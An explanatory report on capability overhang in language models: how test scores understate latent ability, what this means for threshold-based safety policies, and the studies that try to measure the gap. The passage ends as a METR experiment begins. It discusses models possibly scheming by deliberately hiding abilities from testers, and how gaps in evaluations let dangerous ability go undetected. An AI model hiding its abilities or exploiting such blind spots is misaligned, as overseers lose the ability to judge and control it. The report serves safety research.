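# Does Capability Overhang Undermine the Assumption of Smooth, Observable Progress Toward AI Thresholds?

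## What capability overhang means and what threshold policies assume

Capability overhang is the gap between what an AI system can do and what anyone has observed it do. The term applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers do not program these models' abilities one by one, and often discover an ability only by testing for it. A model may therefore have a skill for months or years before somebody finds the instruction, tool or extra training that brings it out.

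The gap matters to AI companies and governments because many of their safety rules depend on thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability, or of a stand-in such as the computing power used in training, at which a policy requires new safeguards or a halt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework of this kind. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Under a capability threshold, a developer whose model tests below the line does not have to add safeguards, even if the model's real ability is already above it.

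### Why one model has several levels of performance

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The model acquires skills such as arithmetic and translation because they help with prediction, not because developers set them as goals. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the phrase "discovered, not designed" for what a new model can do.

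The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on smaller, chosen material, such as examples of instructions carried out well or tasks whose answers a program can check. The finished model then responds to a prompt, the text that a user or a program supplies. Many products also run the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. A model can also have more or less running time to write out long reasoning or make many attempts at one problem.

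A test score depends on both the model and how it is used. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the model's score on a given test and the score it would get with better elicitation.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) measured one such gap in GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. The researchers used MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, such as working out what a group of 15 people will pay at a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and the 8 children in the group eat free. They varied the prompts without changing the model's parameters. The largest GPT-3 model got 3.3% of the problems right when simply asked for the answer. It got 19.0% right when the researchers opened its reply with "Let's think step by step", let it write out its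 working and then asked for the result. Putting eight worked solutions before the question, a method introduced in 2022, raised the score to 44.3%, compared with 8.1% for eight examples that gave only the answers.

Accuracy of the original GPT-3 models on MultiArith, in percent, by number of parameters:

| Prompt | 0.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
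| Eight examples, bare answers | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 |
| Eight examples, worked solutions | 4.3 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 44.3 |

A tester who asked the questions plainly in 2020 would have seen nearly flat scores across the four models and expected that trend to continue. The steep rise in the bottom row appears only with a prompting method that researchers published about two years later.

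People more often quote another result from the same paper, a rise from 17.7% to 78.7%, but it comes from a later model with different post-training, so it is weaker evidence of latent abilities in the 2020 GPT-3. Adding the sentence also doesn't help on every task. On one set of common-sense questions, it lowered the later model's score from 68.8% to 64.6%. The wording matters too. "Let's think" alone reached only 57.5% on MultiArith, and "Abrakadabra!" did slightly worse than adding nothing. A tester has little way of knowing beforehand which tasks a better prompt would greatly improve.

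Giving a model more running time can have an equally large effect. On GSM8K, another set of mathematical word problems, Kojima and colleagues report that Google's PaLM model scored 12.5% with a plain question and 43.0% with step-by-step prompting. It reached 70.1% when it made 40 attempts and the researchers took the most common answer. Scaffolds sometimes add much less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* put Claude Opus 4's score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, at 67% with only a command line and 74% with a fuller scaffold. Because gains on different tests aren't directly comparable, some researchers convert them into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

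The size of the overhang depends partly on how much help the model is allowed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced, and warns that this may be very different from what it can do in realistic conditions. Taken literally, this definition sets no upper limit, because enough further training turns any model into a different and better one. Latent capability is a more usable notion for policy, meaning what a model could do with the best prompting, tools, further training and running time that someone could realistically supply. A prompt that anyone could have typed in 2020 clearly counts as realistic help, but a training method invented years later is harder to classify, so two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about the size of the overhang.

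### From idle hardware to hidden ability

The term "overhang" entered AI forecasting through discussions of hardware. Computing power was getting cheaper every year, even though no one might yet know how to build a humanlike AI. If the method came late, many machines able to run it would already exist. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), which reported a talk given with Carl Shulman, therefore held that an early "singularity", meaning a runaway rise in machine intelligence, would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. A blog post, *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), quoted a warning about a "massive hardware overhang", in which the first AI would run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the forecasting group AI Impacts, later defined the term as any situation where enough hardware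 to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software does. The argument that a pause in AI development would build up an overhang comes from this idea.

After GPT-3's release, Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) used "overhang" in a new sense, to mean a state in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but have not done so because nobody realised it was possible. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital. They could therefore already afford a project 100 times larger, at $1 billion or more, and Jones thought one might come within months. Because this overhang consisted of systems that nobody had yet built, no test of GPT-3 could have measured it.

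Jack Clark, a former OpenAI employee and a co-founder of Anthropic, used "overhang" to describe undiscovered capabilities within a model. In the week of GPT-4's release, he wrote in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 321* (Clark, 2023), that the model, "like GPT-3 before it, has a capability overhang". He said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, so the full range of possible misuse was also unknown. Users would find out over the coming months and years. Clark inferred this from GPT-4's jumps on hard benchmarks, its new ability to take in images and its much longer input limit. This was a forecast, and he gave no before-and-after score for GPT-4.

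Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* reproduces remarks about GPT-3 by Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research before he left to co-found Anthropic. According to Amodei, OpenAI found while training GPT-3 that it could speak Italian and write Python, which nobody had anticipated. Staff learned that it could also make websites in JavaScript from a user's tweet after release. Amodei said he was concerned that a developer might make a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

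By this time the vocabulary had become a muddle. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) found no consensus on what "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang" meant, and advised people to define the terms or drop them. Three things still go by the name of overhang:

- **Unused hardware** is computing power that could train or run stronger systems than now exist.
- **Unelicited ability** is skill that an existing model has and that nobody has yet drawn out of it.
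- **Unused products** are known abilities that firms and households have not put to work, which is what OpenAI has meant by "capability overhang" in writing about slow adoption.

Chip sales and adoption surveys give outsiders some evidence of unused hardware and products. Unelicited abilities leave no comparable evidence, and they are the form of overhang that can make safety test results wrong. In the rest of this report, "capability overhang" means unelicited ability unless otherwise noted. In a July 2026 talk at the OpenAI Forum, the information theorist Lav Varshney argued that AI policy needs better technical accounts of capability overhang, beyond historical analogy and statistical extrapolation.

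### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model's general level of capability does not reveal its hidden skills, which makes those skills more troubling for regulators. Clark, a co-author, applied this thesis to GPT-4 in the newsletter remark a year later.

Developers can forecast a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If they scale up model size, data and computing power in the right proportions, loss falls along a power law, roughly L = a·C^(−b), where C is training compute and a and b are constants fitted to smaller runs. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same fraction, and this holds over several orders of magnitude. Companies can therefore invest in a larger model with some confidence that it will be better on average.

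A model's performance on a particular task need not follow its average performance. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. On a broad multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, in which single days vary far more than seasonal averages. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might be asked to write, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance changes smoothly.

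These examples are somewhat less dramatic than they look. GPT-3's climb from 8% to 80% spans a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between, and testing models of intermediate sizes might have shown a steep rise that gave some warning. A developer that grows its models in such large steps will still be surprised.

The paper's other argument is closer to capability overhang in the strict sense. A language model accepts any input on any subject, so an entire area of competence can stay unknown until someone enters the right prompt. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. The model already had this ability while the public was using it, but the people deploying it had thought its abilities were narrower.

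### What a threshold policy assumes

A policy that waits for a threshold before it demands safeguards relies on three claims about the world.

1. **Progress is gradual.** Successive models approach a dangerous ability in steps small enough that none goes from clearly safe to clearly dangerous at once.
2. **Tests can see it.** A model's score reflects, within some known margin, the most that anyone could realistically get out of it.
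3. **The signal comes early enough to act.** The warning time, from the first sign that a threshold is near to the moment a model crosses it, is longer than the safeguards take to build.

Policy documents rarely set out these assumptions together, though they rely on them openly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that evaluations can measure when a model reaches a threshold, as long as testers have done sufficient elicitation. The template policy in *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, commits a developer to adopt robust safeguards before its models develop hazardous capabilities, which the developer can time only if it has some warning that those capabilities are close. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* goes further, arguing that red lines, evaluations and companies' scaling policies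 all depend on there being no overhang. That seems too strong, because a policy can still work despite an overhang if the people writing it know roughly how large the overhang is and set the warning threshold low enough.

Under an if-then commitment, the simplest form of threshold policy, a developer whose model has capability X must delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, sets it out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his example, X is the ability to walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, and Y includes ensuring that consumers cannot easily get such help from the model.

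No one can test for X directly, because the full experiment would have novices produce and release a weapon. Developers usually set an easier task, such as answering chemistry and biology questions, and reason that a model that does badly on it could not replace an expert adviser. This reasoning is sound only if the low score comes from a lack of ability and not from a poor prompt. A developer that trains a larger model after a low score is also assuming that the new model will do only somewhat better, rather than pass both the easier test and the weapon threshold at once.

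Eventually the scores approach the level of concern, and the developer begins working in earnest to protect the model's parameters from theft and to build safeguards that withstand jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. This work is slow. Anthropic said its security and other safety teams had to greatly expand hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next level of protection in time. The rule works if the developer can finish preparing before the scores reach the level of concern.

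Karnofsky acknowledges in his primer that a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability might show it with different prompts, fine-tuning or tools. He proposes giving experienced researchers the time and resources to elicit the model's best performance, and having the rule take effect when the model is close to the ability but doesn't yet have it. Skilled testing narrows the gap between what the tests show and what the model can do, and the early trigger covers the rest, provided someone can estimate how large it is. In 2020, testers could have given GPT-3 eight example questions and answers, recorded a score of 8.1%, and had no way to know that the same model could reach 44.3%.

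## How a hidden gap shortens warning time, and the main replies

How low an alarm has to be to allow for a gap that testers can't see is a matter of simple arithmetic.

Suppose a model's capability, measured for instance by the length of software task it can complete, doubles every d months. A policy sets its threshold at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours and its alarm at 4-hour tasks, so the safety buffer, b, is two doublings. Latent capability is g doublings ahead of observed capability, and the developer tests the model every t months.

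When observed capability reaches the alarm line, latent capability is already g doublings above it. That leaves b − g doublings before the threshold, which take (b − g) × d months. The developer may also have run its last test just before the scores would have reached the line, in which case the alarm sounds up to t months late. If someone can close the gap, the warning left is at worst:

(b − g) × d − t months

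A user might close the gap by finding a better prompt, or a thief might close it by copying the parameters and training them further. As long as nobody can bring out an ability, it does no harm, and the warning time is the full b × d − t.

In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for largely software tasks. If d = 3.6, b = 2 and testing is continuous (t = 0), the developer gets 7.2 months of warning when there is no gap. If g = 1.5, a model that scores at 4 hours could actually manage about 11, and the warning falls to 1.8 months. If g = 2, there is no warning. The values of b and g are illustrative, not measurements.

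Worst-case warning in months, with a buffer of two doublings:

| Gap (doublings) | d = 3.6, continuous tests | d = 3.6, tests every 3 months | d = 7, continuous tests | d = 7, tests every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 14 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

A negative number means the alarm sounds after latent capability has crossed the threshold. Testing every three months can delay the alarm by up to three months, which would use up two-fifths of the gap-free warning at the faster pace and about a fifth at the slower one. The average delay is half as long if scores are equally likely to reach the line at any point between tests. Slower progress lengthens the warning only while the buffer is larger than the gap, and once the two are equal, there is no warning at either pace.

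Some warning may not be enough, because safeguards take time to build. If they take s months, the buffer has to be at least g + (s + t) / d doublings. With six months of work, tests every three months and a gap of 1.5, the buffer has to be four doublings at the faster pace, so a policy with a 16-hour threshold would need its alarm at 1-hour tasks. At the slower pace, an alarm at about 2.3 hours would be enough. A developer that doesn't know g can't calculate the buffer it needs, and if it guesses high to be safe, it will start expensive work for models that are far from dangerous.

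### Constant gaps, closing gaps and sudden jumps

The formula uses only the size of the gap when the alarm sounds. The progress testers see before then depends on how the gap has been changing.

If the gap stays constant, observed capability follows the same curve as latent capability but g × d months later, which is 5.4 months for a gap of 1.5 doublings at the faster pace. Progress is gradual in this case, but the claim that it is observable through tests fails. If the gap takes up enough of the buffer, so does the claim that the signal comes early enough. For those 5.4 months, test scores would show a regular trend still approaching the 16-hour line, although the model could already do 16-hour tasks for anyone who knew how to ask. A smooth trend is therefore good evidence of how fast capability is growing but weak evidence of how far away the threshold is. Testers who know the size of a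 constant gap can lower the alarm by the same amount and recover the full 7.2 months.

A gap that closes slowly makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose testers get steadily better at elicitation and close a gap of 1.5 doublings over 18 months. Latent capability doubles every 3.6 months throughout, but the scores double about every 2.8. Once the gap is gone, the scores return to the slower rate, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a slowdown in AI. Progress still looks gradual, and the tests understate the model's capability by less each month. The warning comes too late only if the scores trigger the alarm while much of the gap remains. A widening gap is more worrying. If it widens at the same rate, the scores double only every 5.1 months, so progress looks slower than it is while the tests are getting worse.

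A gap can also close suddenly, when somebody finds a prompt, tool or training method that brings out most of the hidden ability at once. Worked solutions did this for GPT-3's arithmetic. Observed capability then jumps even though latent capability hasn't changed, so anyone relying on test scores can't assume that progress is gradual. With a gap of 1.5 doublings, a model that scored 3.9 hours, just short of the alarm, would score about 11 hours the next day. With a gap somewhat larger than the buffer, the model would pass the alarm and the threshold together. The new method may also work on models that developers tested, found safe and released long before.

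This assumes that a tester finds the method. If an attacker finds it first and keeps it secret, the scores don't change and give no warning, so a visible jump in scores is the better outcome.

### The case that alarms already come too late

Gabriel Alfour's 2025 LessWrong post, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, argues in effect that existing policies may be in the bottom row of the table or below it. Alfour starts with GPT-3. People discovered most of its known abilities only after its release, and Alfour reports the same experience from studying open-source models at Conjecture, an AI company.

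Companies could reduce the gap by studying the models they have, but they are racing to build the next ones. Alfour imagines a company that starts on a new generation only when it is confident it has got everything out of the current one. No real company works like this, so a model that has just reached a red line in tests may have untapped abilities well past it. Alfour also expects people to underestimate the gap, because they tend to treat what they don't know as if it didn't exist.

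This is a good argument that g is above zero, but a much weaker one that g is larger than b, which is the condition for a red line to come too late. The post doesn't estimate either quantity, and most of the discussion in the comments is about whether anyone can estimate them.

One commenter's best guess was that the gap had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. The main reason is reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt many tasks and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This works as a kind of automatic elicitation, searching through far more attempts than a human tester who tries a few dozen prompts. If a company has done this on a large scale, there shouldn't be much easy improvement left on those tasks, at least when the model runs for about as long as it did in training.

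Alfour answered that the gap had grown in some respects, because of the speed and money of the race, and shrunk in others, because people had already found the easiest gains. Alfour mainly argued that the gap exists and that people have "consistently under-estimated" it, and said that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brings massive returns. That may be true for ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about professional testing teams, which have presumably already learned to write good prompts.

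The same commenter pointed out a more serious limit to the reinforcement learning argument. It applies only to the kinds of task that companies train on, mostly those whose answers a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. Companies have no commercial reason to train a model to help build biological weapons. The commenter thought it pretty plausible that a decent amount of elicitation effort would get much more of this help from existing models, which would make models with downloadable parameters more dangerous than they seem. So the gap may be smallest for the skills that companies sell and larger for some of the skills that safety thresholds cover.

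### Whether anyone can put a bound on the gap

For tasks outside that training, the commenter suggested a rough bound. Testers would assume that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on messy, hard-to-check tasks as it does on the tasks companies train on heavily. If a model can finish 4-hour coding tasks but seems to manage only half-hour tasks in some messier kind of work, testers would treat it as capable of 4 hours at both, so the gap would be at most three doublings. Working out how performance transfers between kinds of task isn't trivial, but the commenter thought this would often give a conservative bound that "isn't too scary".

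The other comments show why a bound is easier to get than an estimate. One participant thought that models' mistakes in VendingBench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and in AI Village, where AI agents use computers to pursue open-ended goals in public, came largely from poor elicitation. The same errors were much rarer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had a better scaffold and more reinforcement learning behind it. Another replied that models are worse at using a computer's graphical interface than at coding, so the extra mistakes were weak evidence of hidden ability. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Setting a bound doesn't require knowing, because it assumes the worst case, in which the mistakes hide real ability. If the models actually lack that ability, the warning will come too early.

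David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, accepted that a rough bound might be useful but didn't think it was enough for a high level of assurance, because of "unknown unknowns". A bound based on coding allows for a model being as good at other things as it is at coding, but not for it being better at something nobody has thought to test. The first commenter had raised a similar possibility, that people might learn to draw out narrow superhuman skills, but noted that we haven't really seen this happen. A bound that is usually right is good enough for a company deciding when to begin security work, but probably not for one claiming to have shown that a model can't cause a catastrophe.

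Krueger also gave a reason to expect the gap to widen. Present elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems, and they seem more likely to get worse gradually than to work perfectly and then suddenly stop. The usual reply is that such a gap would open only if a model were scheming, meaning deliberately hiding what it can do, and that models mostly aren't doing so yet. Krueger doubts that scheming is all-or-nothing or that testers would be sure to catch it, since its effects could look like an ordinary failure of elicitation. Krueger called this argument new and didn't stand by it strongly, but if it is right, test scores will rise more slowly than the ability they are meant to measure.

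### Running time and gains found years later

The commenter who proposed the bound also estimated one part of the gap. By spending vast sums on running time, comparable to a skilled person's wages or well above them, and using it more effectively than people do now, someone might get abilities 6 to 12 months early. The commenter didn't expect much more than that, because OpenAI's GPT-5 was already fairly expensive at its highest reasoning setting and the returns to further running time didn't look amazing. Krueger objected to part of this reasoning, arguing that even if GPT-5 makes decent use of its running time, a much better use may exist.

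The commenter considers the gap modest and stable, but a gap of 6 to 12 months would still use up a good part of the two-doubling buffer in the worked example. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that buffer lasts 7.2 months. A 6-month gap would leave 1.2 months of warning, and a 12-month gap would make the alarm almost five months late. This may be too pessimistic, because progress was probably slower in 2025, and extra running time may add a fixed number of doublings rather than months. If a doubling took seven months when the commenter wrote, 6 to 12 months was about 0.9 to 1.7 doublings, which at today's pace would leave between one and four months of warning.

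The cost limits who can exploit this part of the gap. A government or a large company could spend many times a skilled worker's wages on running a model, but a lone criminal usually couldn't. So g depends on who is trying to close the gap as well as on the model, and a developer worried about theft by a state should assume a larger g than one worried about ordinary users.

A more sceptical participant saw no substantial gap and asked for a concrete example of a useful task that current models fail at but could do if given, say, a general scaffold. In this person's experience, models failed because they weren't clever enough, for instance on difficult bugs or questions about unfamiliar code with complicated logic. Elicitation methods also tend to be specific to one task and to need a lot of human thought, so the human is partly solving the problem.

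Alfour replied that in three years people will know far more about what today's models can do, just as they now know more about the models of three years ago. Being unable to think of an example today is therefore uninformative, unless the person has seriously tried to get more out of models and failed. On this view, an evaluation can be trusted only if its testers are better at elicitation than researchers will be in the next two, five or ten years.

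That standard is too strict for deciding whether to continue training but about right for deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, because gains that arrive late matter much more in the second case. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the best models gain ten doublings in three years. If someone then finds a trick that adds 1.5 doublings to a model from today, that model will still be far behind the newest systems, and any policy that sets the pace of their development will no longer depend on it. But a developer that publishes a model's parameters after judging it below the threshold can't withdraw them, so a trick found three years later can still push the model over the threshold.

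Another participant also made Alfour's claim more testable by asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could, with maximum elicitation, match current ones. If they could, the gap was at least that many months wide. The evidence offered in the thread was mixed. One commenter noted that METR had worked hard on scaffolds for its own tests and had beaten many commercial ones, yet gained less than it would have by waiting six months for companies to improve their post-training. The commenter took this as a sign that better scaffolds wouldn't have changed METR's results drastically. But they also saw the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, as evidence that a post-training gap had existed, and they were unsure how much of it remained.

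Research into the gap also makes AI systems more capable, because a technique that draws more out of an old model will probably work on a newer one. Alfour criticised METR on these grounds, arguing that it either misses the relevant abilities and creates false confidence, or does competitive elicitation work in public. Testers can partly avoid this dilemma by reporting the size of a gap without publishing how they closed it. Another participant in the thread similarly suggested that if an odd prompt made even GPT-3 explain how to build a new bioweapon, policymakers should be told this was possible, but the prompt should stay secret.

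### When the gap is a matter of chance

The warning-time formula treats the gap g as fixed, but a set of tests may catch one ability early and miss another for a long time. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the gap as random, with its likely size depending on how well the tests cover each level of danger.

They place danger on a single scale and assume that evaluators can rank tests by the level each one detects. A sensitivity rate, r, describes how good the tests are at each level. The estimate of a system's danger is the highest level at which any test finds the ability. Tests above the system's true level always come back negative, so there are no false alarms and the estimate can only be too low. If the true level is y and the estimate is ŷ, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some value x is:

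P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

This is the chance that the tests find nothing between x and the true level. If the rate is k everywhere, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than z is e^(−kz), and the average shortfall settles at 1/k. Doubling the sensitivity of the tests therefore halves the average shortfall.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak one that is a quarter as sensitive. On average, the strong set detects the crossing half a step late and the weak set about one and a half steps late. Because the weak set covers every level evenly, it still does fairly well, with just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

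Detection gets much worse when test coverage is uneven. If sensitivity collapses beyond level 6, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the resources to write harder tests, the strong set misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weak set about 40%. The weak set's average delay falls to 1.27 steps, but only because the average excludes the crossings that the set never detects. If the threshold lies beyond the point where tests become sparse, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, and the quality of the tests for milder dangers hardly matters.

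These examples have no buffer, because the clock starts when the system crosses the threshold. If the alarm is instead set two units below the threshold, the chance that it hasn't sounded by the time of the crossing is e^(−2k), where k is the rate. The reported results correspond to rates of 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weak ones, which give chances of about 2% and 37%. The weak tests have an average gap of two units, the same as the buffer. A fixed gap of that size would never leave any warning, while a random gap with that average leaves some warning 63% of the time.

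The same calculation shows why knowing the average gap isn't enough. Assuming even coverage, the buffer has to be about three times the average gap to give a 95% chance of any warning. A developer that measured its average gap carefully and set a buffer of that size would have no warning in more than a third of cases.

Bova and colleagues think detection may get worse with time. In their simulation of a competitive market, companies fund tests generously at first, then cut back as the rewards for releasing models quickly grow. The estimated danger stays fairly close to the true danger for a while. Later, systems outgrow the tests that the early money paid for, and a large gap between estimated and true danger opens just past the threshold, when people may have come to believe they understand the danger. Faster progress also leaves less time to write harder tests, and if each new model is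 a big step up from the last, evaluators have fewer data points from which to judge the trend. Even a prompt warning can fail if a company facing a deadline dismisses the result as a false positive.

Concentrating the tests in one place also isn't enough. When evaluators test only just above the level they think systems have reached, their errors build up, because each guess about where to test next rests on an earlier estimate that was too low. When they test only around the threshold, they can't see systems approaching it and may be reassured when the tests detect nothing. The paper recommends splitting a limited budget between the two, and warns that starting late makes the work harder, because evaluators must build the same tests in less time and with less idea of where to aim them.

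Some of its assumptions favour the tests. It assumes that results carry over from one system to the next and that sensitivity doesn't decline as systems get better at hiding what they can do, although Bova and colleagues discuss the possibility that it does. Other assumptions are unrealistic, such as the single scale of danger and the absence of false positives. Bova and colleagues say that the assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that their numbers are only illustrations. They looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and concluded that the reports didn't contain enough information to work out a sensitivity rate. To work one out, evaluators would also need experiments that check how well calibrated each test is.

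## Experiments on how large the gap is and whether testers can close it

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 tried to measure the gap between what models show and what they can do. One group collected published results on how much various techniques improve a model after its initial training. METR staff measured how much they could improve GPT-4's performance. Another team hid abilities inside small models and checked whether further training would restore them. The models are now several generations old, so the figures are dated, but later work has added to all three studies.

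### The gap in units of training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared techniques that researchers had tried on quite different tests. To do this, they converted the improvement from each technique into a compute-equivalent gain.

The calculation starts with a model that a developer trained with an amount of compute C. The researchers note its score, add the technique and note the new, higher score. They then estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the technique. The gain is the ratio of the two:

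CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the technique improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a gain of 1 means it had no effect. Both training runs should use their compute as efficiently as possible, because a wasteful run distorts the ratio.

One of their examples is a 2021 study by Cobbe and colleagues, which used GPT-3 models and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The researchers had a model attempt 7,500 training problems 100 times each, then trained a copy of it, called the verifier, to judge whether a solution was right. For each new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions, and the system submits the one the verifier rates highest. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had received only ordinary training on the same problems.

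OpenAI had pretrained both models on the same amount of text, so their training compute differed by about the same ratio as their sizes. Davidson and colleagues put that ratio at 26 (the smaller model really has about 6.7 billion parameters). The small model outperformed the large one, so a plain model would have needed more than 26 times the small model's compute to match it, which puts the gain above 26.

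Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the compute that had gone into the model. Using it takes much more, because writing and rating 100 solutions requires about 200 times as much compute as writing one. Even with a model 26 times smaller than the 175-billion-parameter model, that is roughly eight times the compute the larger model needs for a single answer. The technique therefore shifts compute from training, which only a few companies can afford, to running the model, which anyone with a small number of important questions can afford.

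Davidson and colleagues went through fourteen examples in detail. Most had a gain above 5 and some were above 20, usually for a one-time cost of under 1% of the original training compute. A selection:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Running cost, multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Above 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
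| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one broad language test; about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffold that searches through possible actions | Above 10 in programming | None | 80 |
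| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | Above 67 in mathematics; about 5 in other science | 10% | 1 |
| Training to follow instructions | Above 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

The paper cites an estimate of about $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. 1% of that is $500,000, and the verifier's 0.05% is $25,000, excluding labour. Far more people can afford $25,000 than $50 million, so a rule that covers only large training runs would miss most of the people who could improve a model this way.

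These gains can't go directly into the formula for warning time, which measures the gap in doublings of capability, but they can be roughly converted into time. If developers increased training compute tenfold every two years, a rate chosen only for illustration, a gain of 5 would equal 1.4 years of growth in training compute and a gain of 26 would equal 2.8 years. Both are longer than the 6 to 12 months that a commenter on Alfour's post expected from extra running time. But the conversion overstates the gap because developers also find more efficient ways to train. A gain on one test is also weak evidence of gains on others.

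### Why the gains may be too high, and why nobody can add them up

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own but relied on papers whose authors wanted to show a new technique at its best, and so had some reason to choose tests that suited it. The gain above 3,900 is an extreme case, because it is based on how often human raters preferred a model's answers, and the developers had trained the model to produce answers that raters prefer.

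A gain can also be high because larger training runs barely help on a particular test, so matching even a modest improvement would take an enormous C′. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from a few data points and estimated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on a set of competition mathematics problems. They described some of their extrapolated estimates as implausibly high. For many scaffolds the ratio is meaningless, because a model without tools can't browse the web or run code no matter how long it is trained.

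The measured gain from step-by-step prompting depends heavily on which models are compared. The figure of 9 comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size and was therefore a weak baseline. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with a later set of models, which Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, put at about 1.5 on several tasks. Other biases make estimates too low. Larger models often benefit more from a technique, as GPT-3's arithmetic did from worked solutions, so a gain measured on a small model may understate the gain on a large one.

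A developer setting a safety buffer needs to know the combined gain from all the techniques. If two techniques each had a gain of 10 and worked independently, their combined gain would be 100. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is usually much lower than independence would imply, but they found too few papers reporting gains both separately and together to estimate how much lower.

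Lifland and colleagues tried to get further with a formula. They estimated a total gain for each of five kinds of technique (tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing between answers, and better training data), ranked the totals from the largest, G₀, to the smallest, G₄, and shrank every one after the first:

combined gain = G₀ × G₁^M × G₂^(M²) × G₃^(M³) × G₄^(M⁴)

M ranges from 0, where only the largest gain counts, to 1, where every gain counts in full. They chose 0.6, which they called arbitrary, and found that the combined gain had grown about tenfold a year.

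The last totals in their table are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With M at 0.6, these combine to about 46,000, but the result is about 3,200 with M at 0.4 and about 2.4 million with M at 0.8. M is a guess, and the result varies too much with it to be used for setting a buffer. Lifland and colleagues didn't suggest using it that way. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments, ideally on tests of dangerous abilities.

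New techniques have continued to appear since 2023. Reasoning training is probably the largest advance. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates, with wide uncertainty, that it improved results on some mathematics and science tests as much as using roughly 10 times more training compute would have.

### What METR could add to GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment of the kind the earlier review lacked. METR had been advising developers to allow a safety buffer for later improvements to a model. To see how large the buffer should be, its staff tried to make GPT-4 a better agent, meaning a model that works through a task in a series of actions.

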